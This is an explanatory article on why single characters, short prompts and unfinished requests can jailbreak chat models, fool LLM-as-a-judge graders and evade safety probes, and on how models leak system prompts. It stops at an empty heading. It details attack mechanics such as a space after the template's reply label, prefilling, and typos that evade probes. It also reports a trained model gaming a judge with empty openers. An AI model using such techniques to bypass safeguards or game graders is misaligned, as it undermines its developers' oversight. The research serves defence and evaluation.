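# Why very small inputs can defeat a language model's safeguards when elaborate attacks fail

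## How a chat model comes to refuse, and what counts as a small change

A chat model is a large language model that its developers have trained to answer messages and to decline some of them, such as requests for help with a burglary or a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks are elaborate, such as role-play scenarios several paragraphs long, programs that repeatedly rewrite a request, and conversations that gradually approach the forbidden topic. Others are as small as a single space, which was enough in one experiment. Short questions have also led models to print their system prompt, the often hidden instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

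Why would a very small input defeat safeguards that had withstood a long and careful attack, and what would the answer show about where safety behaviour is located in a network? Before explaining why small inputs beat elaborate attacks, we need to test whether they do. They may do so for some models and kinds of access but not others, and part of the apparent difference may come from researchers counting success in different ways.

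### From request to refusal

Suppose a user asks gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, for instructions on breaking into a house. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units the model reads and writes, which are often words or parts of words. The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The tokenizer works on spelling alone, so an extra space or a capital letter can change the tokens it produces.

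The software then wraps these tokens in a chat template, a set of fixed markers and role labels that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. OpenAI's template gives the system more authority than the developer, and the developer more than the user. It also has separate channels for the model's reasoning and the answer the user sees. Other model developers mark the same roles with entirely different tokens (*The Self-Correction Illusion*, 2026), so an edit to one model family's template has no exact counterpart in another's.

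Each token has a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. From it the model starts a running vector at that token's position, 2,880 numbers long in gpt-oss. This running vector is the residual stream. Each of the model's 24 layers reads from it and adds to it, partly by bringing in information from earlier positions. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

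p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) writes the probability of each token as p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}), meaning that it depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just generated. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can get a refusal on one run and something else on the next. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities.

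This loop has no separate step for refusing. A refusal is text like any other, and it starts when a token that opens an apology scores higher than the tokens that would open a helpful answer. Reasoning models such as gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3 can write out their reasoning before the visible answer, but a few template tokens control whether they do. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025), which is not about jailbreaks, added a channel header to the input so that gpt-oss would go straight to its answer during fine-tuning.

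Training makes the apology score higher than the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful instructions. The base version, trained only to continue text, produced harmful output for 68.6% of them, while the chat version produced none.

Two sorts of training make the difference. In supervised fine-tuning the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with written refusals, and adjusts the weights so that each successive token of the refusal becomes more probable. Preference training works on whole replies, a contrast that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, draws. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r such that

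P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to score replies by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r_chosen and r_rejected are its scores for the preferred and rejected replies in a pair. The chat model then learns to write replies that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

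The resulting refusals are rather formulaic. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of the cases that Qi and colleagues tested. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, which they call shallow safety alignment. The chat template also matters. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports models' safety scores with parts of the template removed. Models trained to imitate another model's outputs were less safe than before that training under several of these formats, especially those without the markers for the start of the text and the end of a turn. The effect of removing role labels varied by model.

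### Four meanings of "minimal"

An attack may be called "minimal" because the whole input is short, such as a six-word question, or because the attacker changed only one token of a long input. Researchers who work on images usually mean that the numerical distance between the original and altered pictures is small. Some people mean that the attack took little effort to find. An attack can easily be minimal in one of these senses but not in others.

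Numerical distance suits images best. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the state of attack research, give the standard example of a rule that no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range. A limit is needed because repainting a cat as a dog and getting the answer "dog" would show nothing. Text is harder to measure this way because a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another token. Rando and colleagues add that a limit would have little point for jailbreaks anyway, because harmful output counts as a failure whatever the input looked like. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) instead proposes measuring how probable the attack's text is under simple word-sequence statistics and how much computation the attack uses. By that measure, a long fluent paragraph may be a smaller change than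 a short string of gibberish.

Sentiment classification gives a harmless example of how much searching a one-word change can require. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The reviews average 32 words and the vocabulary holds about 30,000, so swapping one word gives nearly a million candidates per review. Trying them all took 415 seconds a review on a graphics processor. The researchers used the classifier's internals to shortlist words with a strong effect on its output, which still left 1,600 candidates for an average review. With this shortlist they flipped 93.5% of the reviews that the classifier had got right, and human raters found that 93% of the altered reviews kept their original sentiment. Finding any flip at all is easier, because many swaps change what the review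 says. The trials are needed to find a swap that preserves the meaning. By contrast, a person can write a two-hundred-word complaint about a film in a minute, and a working classifier will call it negative on the first try.

The length of a jailbreak is also a poor guide to the work needed to produce it. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,664 hours of machine time for finding short strings of adversarial tokens to append to harmful requests. Another attack in the paper was a template with a few sentences of emotional blackmail, placed before the request. Both worked on a version of the small open model Zephyr-7B that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The size of a change did not predict its effect either. Adding one sentence that asked for an affirmative opening raised the success rate of the token strings on that model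 from 54% to 95%, but lowered it from 33% to 19% on the DPO-trained version.

### What the attacker can reach

Attackers also differ in which parts of the process they can see or alter, and "one token" means something different in each case.

| Access | What the attacker can do | What "one token" means there |
|---|---|---|
| User's message only | Send text and read the reply | One token of what the user typed |
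| Chat template or start of the reply | Alter the markers, or write the reply's opening | One marker, or one word of the model's own answer |
| Logits | Read the scores of candidate tokens | A token chosen by how far it moved the scores |
| Weights | Compute gradients, edit the residual stream, retrain | A token found by gradient search, or no change to the text at all |

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers only attacks made through the user's message. The attacker sends one prompt, gets one reply, and cannot see the weights, the system prompt or any safety classifier. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can also write the start of its reply, which researchers call prefilling. Anthropic offered this to Claude users too in 2024, as Qi and colleagues noted. Logits make it easier to search for an attack because they show after each trial whether the model came closer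 to complying, even when every reply is a refusal. An attacker with access to the weights can do far more. OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to bypass its refusals, and that the company could not then revoke access.

A one-token jailbreak can mean adding a token to the user's message or prefilling the first token of the reply, but the two results are not comparable. A token added to the message has to act through the template and every layer, and the model still generates the start of its reply, so success is evidence about how the model processes requests. Prefilling supplies the start of the reply, so success is evidence about how the model continues an opening that somebody else wrote.

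Finding an attack can also require more access than using it. Xu and colleagues describe an insider who computes the potent words from the classifier's gradients and passes them to outsiders who can only submit text, so from outside the attack looks like a lucky choice of word.

### What a success rate counts

Researchers compare jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack produces the forbidden behaviour according to a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. For n requests with up to K replies each, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the usual definition, which amounts to

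ASR = (requests with at least one reply that the judge passes) / n.

Both the judge and K can change the result greatly. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the replies in three ways. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Hmong succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a Qwen3 model graded whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

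Better judges still make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, checked six common judges against human labels. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 replies, but it counted as successful 5.8% of the replies that people had marked as failed jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse on a harder set without outright refusals, where people agreed with only 64.7% of the successes it reported.

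Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how such errors feed through. If an attack truly succeeds with probability α, its expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. At a false positive rate of 5.8%, an attack that never works still scores about 6%. Error rates may also differ by attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that gibberish suffixes tend to draw incoherent replies that judges mistake for compliance, which would flatter short machine-found strings. Elaborate attacks can benefit from lenient judging too. When the researchers behind *MT-JailBench* (2026) required three judges to agree on the outcome of multi-turn attacks, the largest drops came for methods whose own judges had been permissive.

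If each of K tries succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, 90 tries give about a 60% chance and 392 tries give 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a published comparison on Llama-2-13B-Chat, in which one method scored 89% with 392 replies per request to choose from and another scored 31% with one reply per request.

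Sending a harmful request with no changes at all can get past a model's safeguards if it is tried enough times. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests unchanged to Llama-2-7B-Chat. On a single try, none succeeded under any of the three judges. With 100 tries per request, half succeeded under the Qwen3 judge, and about 42% did on the researchers' informal reading. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of 160 plain requests on the same model and reached a success rate of 83%. That is close to the 88% that an earlier study, using a similar judge, reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. Some of the 160 requests were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on dating apps), and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. On those systems too, though, a one-token attack that needed fifty tries has to beat fifty tries of the unchanged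 request.

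## Single characters and very short inputs that flip a model's decision

Researchers at the National University of Singapore found the best-known one-token result by accident. During a separate experiment, they sent the open chat model Vicuna-7B an input with an extra space at the end, and the model often answered harmful requests that it normally refused. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) then deliberately added the space to the end of 14 open models' chat templates. They used 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, and counted a reply as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

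| Model | Harmful replies, normal template | Harmful replies, one space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Guanaco-13B | 12% | 93% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% |
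| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |

The rate rose by at least 37 percentage points on nine of the 14 models. On the other five, it hardly changed or had little room to rise. Falcon-7B already answered most of the requests, and MPT-7B's rise from 15% to 21% could be chance in a sample of 100.

In the preprint of the same paper, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tried the space in different positions in Vicuna's template. It raised the rate to 100% only when it came after the final label, where the model's reply begins. The rate stayed at 3% when the space came at the start of the template, just before the user's request, or just after it. An ordinary user therefore gains nothing by typing a space at the end of a message, because the attacker has to control the template. The space is in effect a blank first token of the model's reply, so the experiment closely resembles prefilling.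 Lin and colleagues present it as a way to study models, not as a practical attack, but they note that an engineer could easily add such a space by accident and not notice.

Characters that look alike on a screen had very different effects. On Vicuna, a double space succeeded 21% of the time, a line break 26% and a tab 6%. Each is a separate entry in the vocabulary, so they are no more alike to the model than any other three tokens. A few punctuation marks succeeded at least 85% of the time, close to the rate for a single space.

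The closed models were more resistant. Lin and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo through developer interfaces that let them start the reply. With the space, Claude stayed at 0% and GPT-3.5 fell from 19% to 15%. Another single token, a digit that would open a numbered list, raised Claude to 28% and GPT-3.5 to 58%. One word of agreement raised Claude to 68% but lowered GPT-3.5 to 14%. The paper's abstract says both models show "the same behavior", which is true of single tokens in general but not of the space.

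Lin and colleagues also searched for the best token automatically with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that normally uses gradients to build an adversarial suffix, which is a string of tokens added after a request to make the model comply. When they limited the search to one token on Vicuna, it kept switching between candidates. The five it picked most often scored between 12% and 81%, lower than the space and the best punctuation marks the researchers had tried by hand.

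That result reflects a limitation of GCG more than of automated search. GCG favors tokens that make one particular agreeable opening more likely, so it can miss a tiny attack when the harmful replies open differently, as many of them did. The published code also excluded the space as a candidate until Lin and colleagues changed it. When they tried single-character tokens one after another, they found many that scored 99% or 100% on Vicuna.

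### From a lone space to a numbered list

The paper's explanation of why a space has this effect starts with how tokenizers treat spaces. A tokenizer's designers build its vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together. Since nearly every English word follows a space, the space usually merges with the word, so a space plus "house" is one token. A space appears as a separate token only where no such merge applies.

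Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of C4, a large collection of web text, through the tokenizers and recorded what followed each lone space. For five of the six distinct tokenizers, it was a number at least 96% of the time. For Falcon's, it was a number 53% of the time and punctuation 34%. A model trained on such text should predict a number after a lone space.

A reply that starts with a number is usually a list, and helpful answers are often lists. Lin and colleagues found that about 27% of 365,184 chatbot replies contained a numbered list, in a dataset that had been filtered to remove refusals. On this account, the space makes the model likely to produce a number, the number begins a list, and the model continues the list instead of refusing.

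To check whether the space changes a model's next-token predictions, the researchers measured the overlap between the k most probable tokens with and without it, for k of 5, 10, 30 and 100. The overlap was very low in the affected models, especially Vicuna and MPT, so the space replaces most of their likely openings. In Llama-2 and Llama-3 the overlap was high, and almost complete at k = 100. However, MPT's rate of harmful replies barely rose, even though its predictions changed about as much as any model's.

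Low overlap shows only that the predictions changed, which many unfamiliar tokens might have caused. If the list account is right, the first token should specifically be a number. Without the space, none of the nine smaller models began its replies with a number. With it, Guanaco did so for 98% of requests, Mistral for 97% and Vicuna for 82%, while the other six never did. Falcon switched to punctuation. ChatGLM, whose harmful replies rose from 8% to 62%, mostly began with a letter in both conditions. The original Llama-7B began with a space in both, yet its harmful replies rose from 1% to 92%. It may have produced a number one token later, which this count would miss, but the evidence for lists is direct in only three models. The 2024 preprint described the shift to numbers as general outside Llama-2 and Llama-3, whereas the 2025 version attributes it only to "several" models.

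Vicuna and Guanaco use Llama-2's tokenizer, and a lone space precedes numbers just as often for all three models, but only Llama-2 kept refusing. Where spaces appear in web text can't explain that difference, so it must come from something in the later training.

With an unmodified template, Llama-2 generated a space as its first token for every request. When the researchers supplied the space themselves, the model went on to a word, presumably the start of its usual refusal. This suggests that an added space has less effect on a model that already begins its replies with one. Lin and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning two copies of Vicuna on 1,000 examples from LIMA, a general set of instructions and answers. They trained one copy on the original examples and the other on the same examples with a space token in front. Afterwards, the space attack succeeded 99% of the time on the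 first copy and 23% on the second.

This is the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the effect followed. It favours a broader explanation than lists, in which fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse from the exact position where its replies normally start. An unexpected token moves the model to a position that fine-tuning never covered, so it falls back on patterns from pretraining. After a lone space, those patterns produce a list in some models and something else in others. This explanation also fits the many other characters that worked, most of which come before letters rather than numbers in web text. It fits the limits of the repair too, since other punctuation still defeated the safeguards of the copy of Vicuna that had learned to expect a space.

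The preprint also contains a mathematical argument that one final token could hide a harmful request from the model. To predict the next token, the last position in the text gathers information from earlier positions, and gives each a weight. In simplified form the weight on position j is

A_j = exp(sᵀHx_j) / Σ_r exp(sᵀHx_r),

where x_j is the vector at position j, s is the vector of the added token and H is a matrix that the model has learned. Suppose that a few vectors q carry the information that the request is harmful. As long as there are fewer of them than the vectors have dimensions, some non-zero s makes sᵀHq = 0 for every one, so the top of the fraction is exp(0) = 1 for each. The sum at the bottom includes exp(sᵀHs), the added token's weight on itself, which grows without limit as s gets longer. The weight on the harmful parts can therefore come as close to zero as one likes.

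The proof shows that such vectors exist, but it doesn't show that the vector for a space is one of them. It also assumes that sᵀHs is positive for every non-zero s. This assumption fails in ordinary models because they divide this work among many attention heads, and each head's H has too low a rank. The argument therefore makes the effect conceivable but doesn't establish that it happens.

### How much of the effect is real compliance

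Scoring replies by whether they lack refusal phrases is risky, as the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues showed. But Lin and colleagues read 80 of the replies in their own experiment and agreed with the automatic score on 74. An error rate of that size can't produce a jump from 3% to 100%.

The errors probably aren't spread evenly, however. In a manual review, the researchers found that characters other than the space were more likely to produce gibberish, so Falcon's rates of nearly 100% for almost every punctuation mark are less reliable. A few letters from other alphabets seemed to defeat even Llama-2, at rates of up to 37%. But some of the appended letters were Cyrillic, and the list of refusal phrases was in English apart from two Chinese entries, so a refusal in Russian would have counted as a success. Lin and colleagues saw models switch languages and refuse, though they don't say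 whether this happened with these letters.

Some of the published examples of successful attacks are also rather mild. When asked for fake news, Vicuna wrote that the moon had landed on the White House. ChatGLM answered a request about identity theft with a numbered list whose first item warned that identity theft is a serious crime. The list replaced the wording of a refusal but kept its substance.

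A model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful response. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B-Base, a model with pretraining but no chat training, on 200 unsafe prompts in a plain question-and-answer layout. The model refused 56.3% of the time and gave harmful responses 27.3% of the time, so at least 16% of its replies were neither. The result also shows that some refusals come from pretraining, so a token that makes a model fall back on its pretraining habits does not necessarily make it less safe.

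With the space, the compliance looks real in most cases. It led Mistral-7B to give a fluent five-step answer to a request about breaking into a government database. The space also did little damage to other abilities. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 38.7% to 36.3% under strict marking.

### Newer models

The one-space experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat on models from 2025 and 2026. Changes to the start of a reply remain a concern for these newer models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study of 32 open and eight commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, warns about services that let users write the start of a reply or submit raw text for completion. Either feature gives an outsider the access that the space attack needs.

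The effect of a single template token is also hard to generalize across models. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* found in its template-removal tests that no single control token consistently explained the loss of safety across model families.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on user requests that had been reworded slightly without changing their meaning. Both models refused more than 94% of the reworded prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one variant that got past a refusal. Requests for harmful texts such as ransom notes got through more than 20% of the time, while requests for working malware never did.

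A model's decision can change even when the prompt doesn't. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, without changing the wording. The model's decision changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. That is close to the third of prompts that flipped in the other study, though the two studies used different models and prompts, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But a small edit that flips a third of prompts across many variants may have no more effect than rerunning the same prompts with different seeds and temperatures. Lin's result on Vicuna is harder to explain by random variation, since the space succeeded on all 100 requests.

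### Judges that accept a blank answer

A single token can also overturn decisions other than refusal. Developers now use language models to grade other models' work. In one common arrangement, a judge model receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and replies yes if the response is correct. Developers then use these verdicts as rewards to train another model.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the weakness when such a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and produced only short openers, such as a phrase promising to work step by step, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct. The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten responses that contained no answer, so every "correct" verdict was an error. Four of the responses were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the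 rest were openers like the word "Solution" in several languages. Some of their results follow for MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and for a mixed set of factual and common-sense questions.

| Judge | Blank space accepted, MATH | Full stop accepted, MATH | Blank space accepted, mixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.4% | 91.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.0% | 78.6% | 49.7% |
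| General-Verifier | 66.8% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| GPT-o1 | 8.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to judge answers, accepted a blank space as a correct solution on two out of three problems but rejected a full stop nearly every time. Claude 4 accepted the blank space on most of the mathematics problems and none of the mixed questions. Claude 4 and Qwen2.5-72B are otherwise good judges, with accuracies of 95.0% and 94.3% on VerifyBench, a public test of judging. General-Verifier was right only 67.7% of the time on the same test, so its weakness goes beyond empty responses.

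Among Qwen2.5 judges, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters made few errors of this kind and judged ordinary inputs well, but the error rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts reduced errors in some cases and greatly increased them in others. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's average error rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

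Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better for mathematics. With only the response and the reference answer to compare, Qwen2.5-72B's average error fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. When the question is present, the judge is probably checking in part whether the reference answer fits the question, and an empty response doesn't interrupt that check. But the error fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

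Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, looked at the decision itself. The judge's first generated token settled the verdict in all of the 2,200 cases that they checked, about half of them under attack. The verdict then depends on one difference of logits,

F = z_No − z_Yes = (w_No − w_Yes)ᵀh + b,

where h is the model's final internal vector, w_No and w_Yes are the fixed vectors that turn it into scores for the two words, and b is a constant. An attack succeeds once it pushes F below zero. A chat model's choice between refusing and complying resembles this, except that many different tokens can open either kind of reply.

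The researchers used each judge's own predictions to generate likely short responses, rather than picking strings by hand, and kept those that changed a no to a yes. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one string in the pool fooled the judge on more than 90% of the wrong answers, counting each answer as a success if any string worked on it. A pool could hold 936 strings, and the median string succeeded about 30% of the time. A string's length was a poor predictor of its effect. On Qwen3-30B, one ordinary word of assent followed by a comma changed the verdict on between 50% and 87% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

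All of these tests replaced the whole response with the string. When Li and colleagues instead added the string to the end of a wrong solution, its average success rate was 58.1% on the specialised judge Omni-Judge, 27.5% on Llama-3.2-3B, and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges. A short string is far more effective alone than when it follows a wrong solution.

The causes of error also differ between judges. Omni-Judge's errors came mostly from special symbols, role markers and similar strings, and filtering these out cut its error rate on unseen strings from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter reduced Qwen3-30B's error rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also caused errors in that model.

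The two studies disagree about Omni-Judge. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space on 49.4% of MATH problems. In the tests by Li and colleagues, all ten of Zhao's strings together fooled it on 0.01%. The difference may come from the wording around the response. Zhao and colleagues gave each specialised judge its own default prompt, while Li and colleagues mention Omni-Judge's native template only for a separate check. If so, a judge's weakness to a blank space depends on both the judge and its prompt, much as the one-space jailbreak depended on both a model and its template.

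Training removes much of the problem. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentences, labelled these incorrect and added them to the training data for a 7-billion-parameter judge. On every dataset, the judge accepted the ten empty responses at most 2.9% of the time, and it agreed with human markers as well as GPT-4o did. Li's new strings still fooled it on up to 9.6% of wrong answers. Li and colleagues then hardened Qwen3-30B against their own strings and used it as the judge when training other models. Five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed into nonsense that the original judge rewarded, but none collapsed with the hardened judge.

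### Filters that misread a typo

Many services also place a separate classifier in front of the chat model to catch harmful messages. An attack gets past it when a small edit makes the classifier mislabel the message but leaves the meaning clear to the chat model.

The tokenizer is again a weak point. *TokSuite* (2025) compared models with different tokenizers and found that typing errors tended to affect models with whole-word tokens more than those with smaller tokens, since one wrong character can break a familiar word into pieces that the model has rarely seen together. A chat model usually has enough context to guess the intended word, but a small classifier that relies on a few telling words may not.

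*LionGuard 2* (2025) tested how random edits affect moderation systems for Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. The researchers made five noisy copies of each test message by changing capitals, punctuation and spelling. They scored the filters by F1, which combines the share of harmful messages caught with the share of alarms that were correct. OpenAI's moderation system fell from 64.0 to 52.2, while LionGuard 2, which the researchers had built for local speech, fell only from 87.1 to 85.6. Its predecessor rose from 58.4 to 64.2. Because the edits were random and a message often had more than one, the test shows how fragile a filter is in ordinary use, but not how much the most effective single-character edit could change its decisions.

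In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a chat model's internal vectors and flag malicious prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, one mistyped letter rotated the vector at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The disturbance faded quickly. In Llama, less than 15% of it remained about ten tokens later.

The end of a message is the vulnerable part because many probes read only the last token. Changing a final question mark to a slash rotated Llama's vector at that token by 26.4 degrees, while the vectors for two entirely different prompts were only 34.6 degrees apart. When David and colleagues put an average of 3.3 ordinary typos near the end of each message, a probe set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless messages caught 85.4% of the malicious ones, down from 97.4%. The chat model mostly gave the same replies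 as it had without the typos.

The researchers' fix supports this explanation. They added a short fixed text after the user's message and had the probe read from there, a few tokens past the typos, which reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Training the probe on messages with typos still left a loss of 3.7 points. This quick fading is also consistent with the one-space experiment, in which a space inside the template had no effect and a space at its very end had a large one, although nobody has measured the fading in Vicuna.

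### Very short and unfinished requests

In some attacks, the whole request is only a few words long. The usual explanation for why they work is that a safeguard needs context to recognise bad intent, and a few ambiguous words provide almost none.

The direct evidence that a very short prompt can flip a model's decision is one entry in the bug-bounty database of 0DIN, a programme Mozilla founded to pay researchers for finding flaws in AI models. *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Super Short Prompt"* describes an extremely brief prompt that obtained information about an illegal drug from DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and Grok 2. 0DIN gave the three results scores of 91, 82 and 82 and rated the severity as low. The entry covers a single topic and omits the number of attempts. It also gives no result for a longer version of the same question, so readers cannot tell whether the brevity mattered.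 The entry's categories include role-play and claims of authority, which are hard to fit into a very short prompt.

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) turned 210 harmful questions into unfinished requests by replacing each question mark with a comma and adding the first words of a possible answer. They tested nine kinds of opening, such as the start of a method or an example, on six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Every model produced harmful text more often for the unfinished versions than for the complete questions, though newer models resisted both better. Openings that introduced a method or a numbered step were the most effective. With hypothetical and self-correcting openings, the models produced harmful text less often than with the complete questions.

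The unfinished request contains every word of the complete one and a few more, so lack of context can't be the reason here. Kim and colleagues found that refusals tended to appear only after the model had finished the sentence. They attribute this to the model's tendency to produce coherent text, in which an apology is unlikely halfway through a sentence. When they fine-tuned Llama to refuse abruptly after some of the openings, most of the openings left out of that training became more effective.

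Their measure of success is generous. A Gemma model rated each reply for harm from 0 to 1, and any score above zero counted as a successful attack, even though the rating instructions describe scores up to 0.2 as containing no harmful content. Some of the printed outputs also continue in the voice of the person asking. Qwen3-32B, for example, followed one complete question with a remark about wanting to test the result in the backyard. Models normally do this when nothing marks the end of the user's turn, which suggests that the experiment fed them raw text without a chat template. If so, an unfinished message may have much less effect in an ordinary chat window, where the template marks the end of the user's turn automatically.

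## Short questions that make models reveal hidden instructions

In July 2024, news sites reported that ChatGPT had printed its hidden instructions after a user wrote only "Hi". The user, F0XMaster on Reddit, posted a long text that named the ChatGPT app, gave the date as 30 June 2024, limited most replies to a sentence or two, and set rules for web browsing and image generation. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just (accidentally) shared all of its secret rules*, OpenAI soon stopped the greeting from revealing the instructions. But when TechRadar's reporter asked for the exact instructions in eight words, ChatGPT still produced what looked like the same text.

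The story about the greeting rests on one person's account. *ChatGPT rules* (2024), an article on the Inquirer's technology site, retold it a few days later but relied on TechRadar. Neither article gives a cause or the number of greetings it took. The reply could have come from a fault in the app's software or from chance, given how many people greet ChatGPT every day. The eight-word request is better evidence because a second person repeated it, but the result is less surprising because the user asked for the instructions.

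It is also unclear how hard OpenAI was trying to keep that text secret. The software developer Simon Willison later got ChatGPT to print the instructions for its study mode, and wrote that OpenAI seems to have mostly stopped preventing this.

Other companies do try to keep their prompts secret. Many apps run on the same few models and differ mainly in their system prompts, so a competitor who obtains the prompt can copy much of the product. Some prompts also contain information that could do direct harm if leaked. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found developers' personal details in 2.9% of the leaked prompts they analysed and passwords, access keys or similar secrets in 1.6%. The developer of one popular travel planner had pasted in the key to a paid map service.

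### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A model that gets a request for its system prompt can make one up, and the invention may look convincing. The surest check is to plant a prompt whose text the researcher already knows. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, did this with 11 models and prompts from three collections. They counted an exact match if every sentence of the true prompt p appeared in the guess g, and an approximate match if

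|LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9,

where |p| is the number of tokens in the prompt and LCS is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. An approximate match thus means that at least 90% of the prompt leaked.

An outsider who attacks a real product can't check a guess against the true prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore sent many differently worded requests and trained a second model to estimate how much of the prompt each reply contained, based on how well the replies agreed. On planted prompts, the guesses that the second model rated as likely successes were right more than 90% of the time for most of the target models they plotted, and about 80% of the time for the weakest, Alpaca-7B.

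Even an officially published prompt may not show whether an extracted one is accurate. Anthropic had published a version of Claude 3's system prompt, but when Zhang and colleagues extracted the prompt in several languages, the results agreed with one another while lacking three of the published sentences and including one extra. The researchers think Anthropic had probably changed the prompt since publishing it.

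Where possible, Yang and colleagues asked developers to confirm leaks. Otherwise, they sent the same query ten times and required at least seven replies to have consistent content, and then two reviewers to agree. This is a weaker check than using different queries, because a model could generate much the same plausible but false prompt each time it gets the same question.

### How often plain requests succeed

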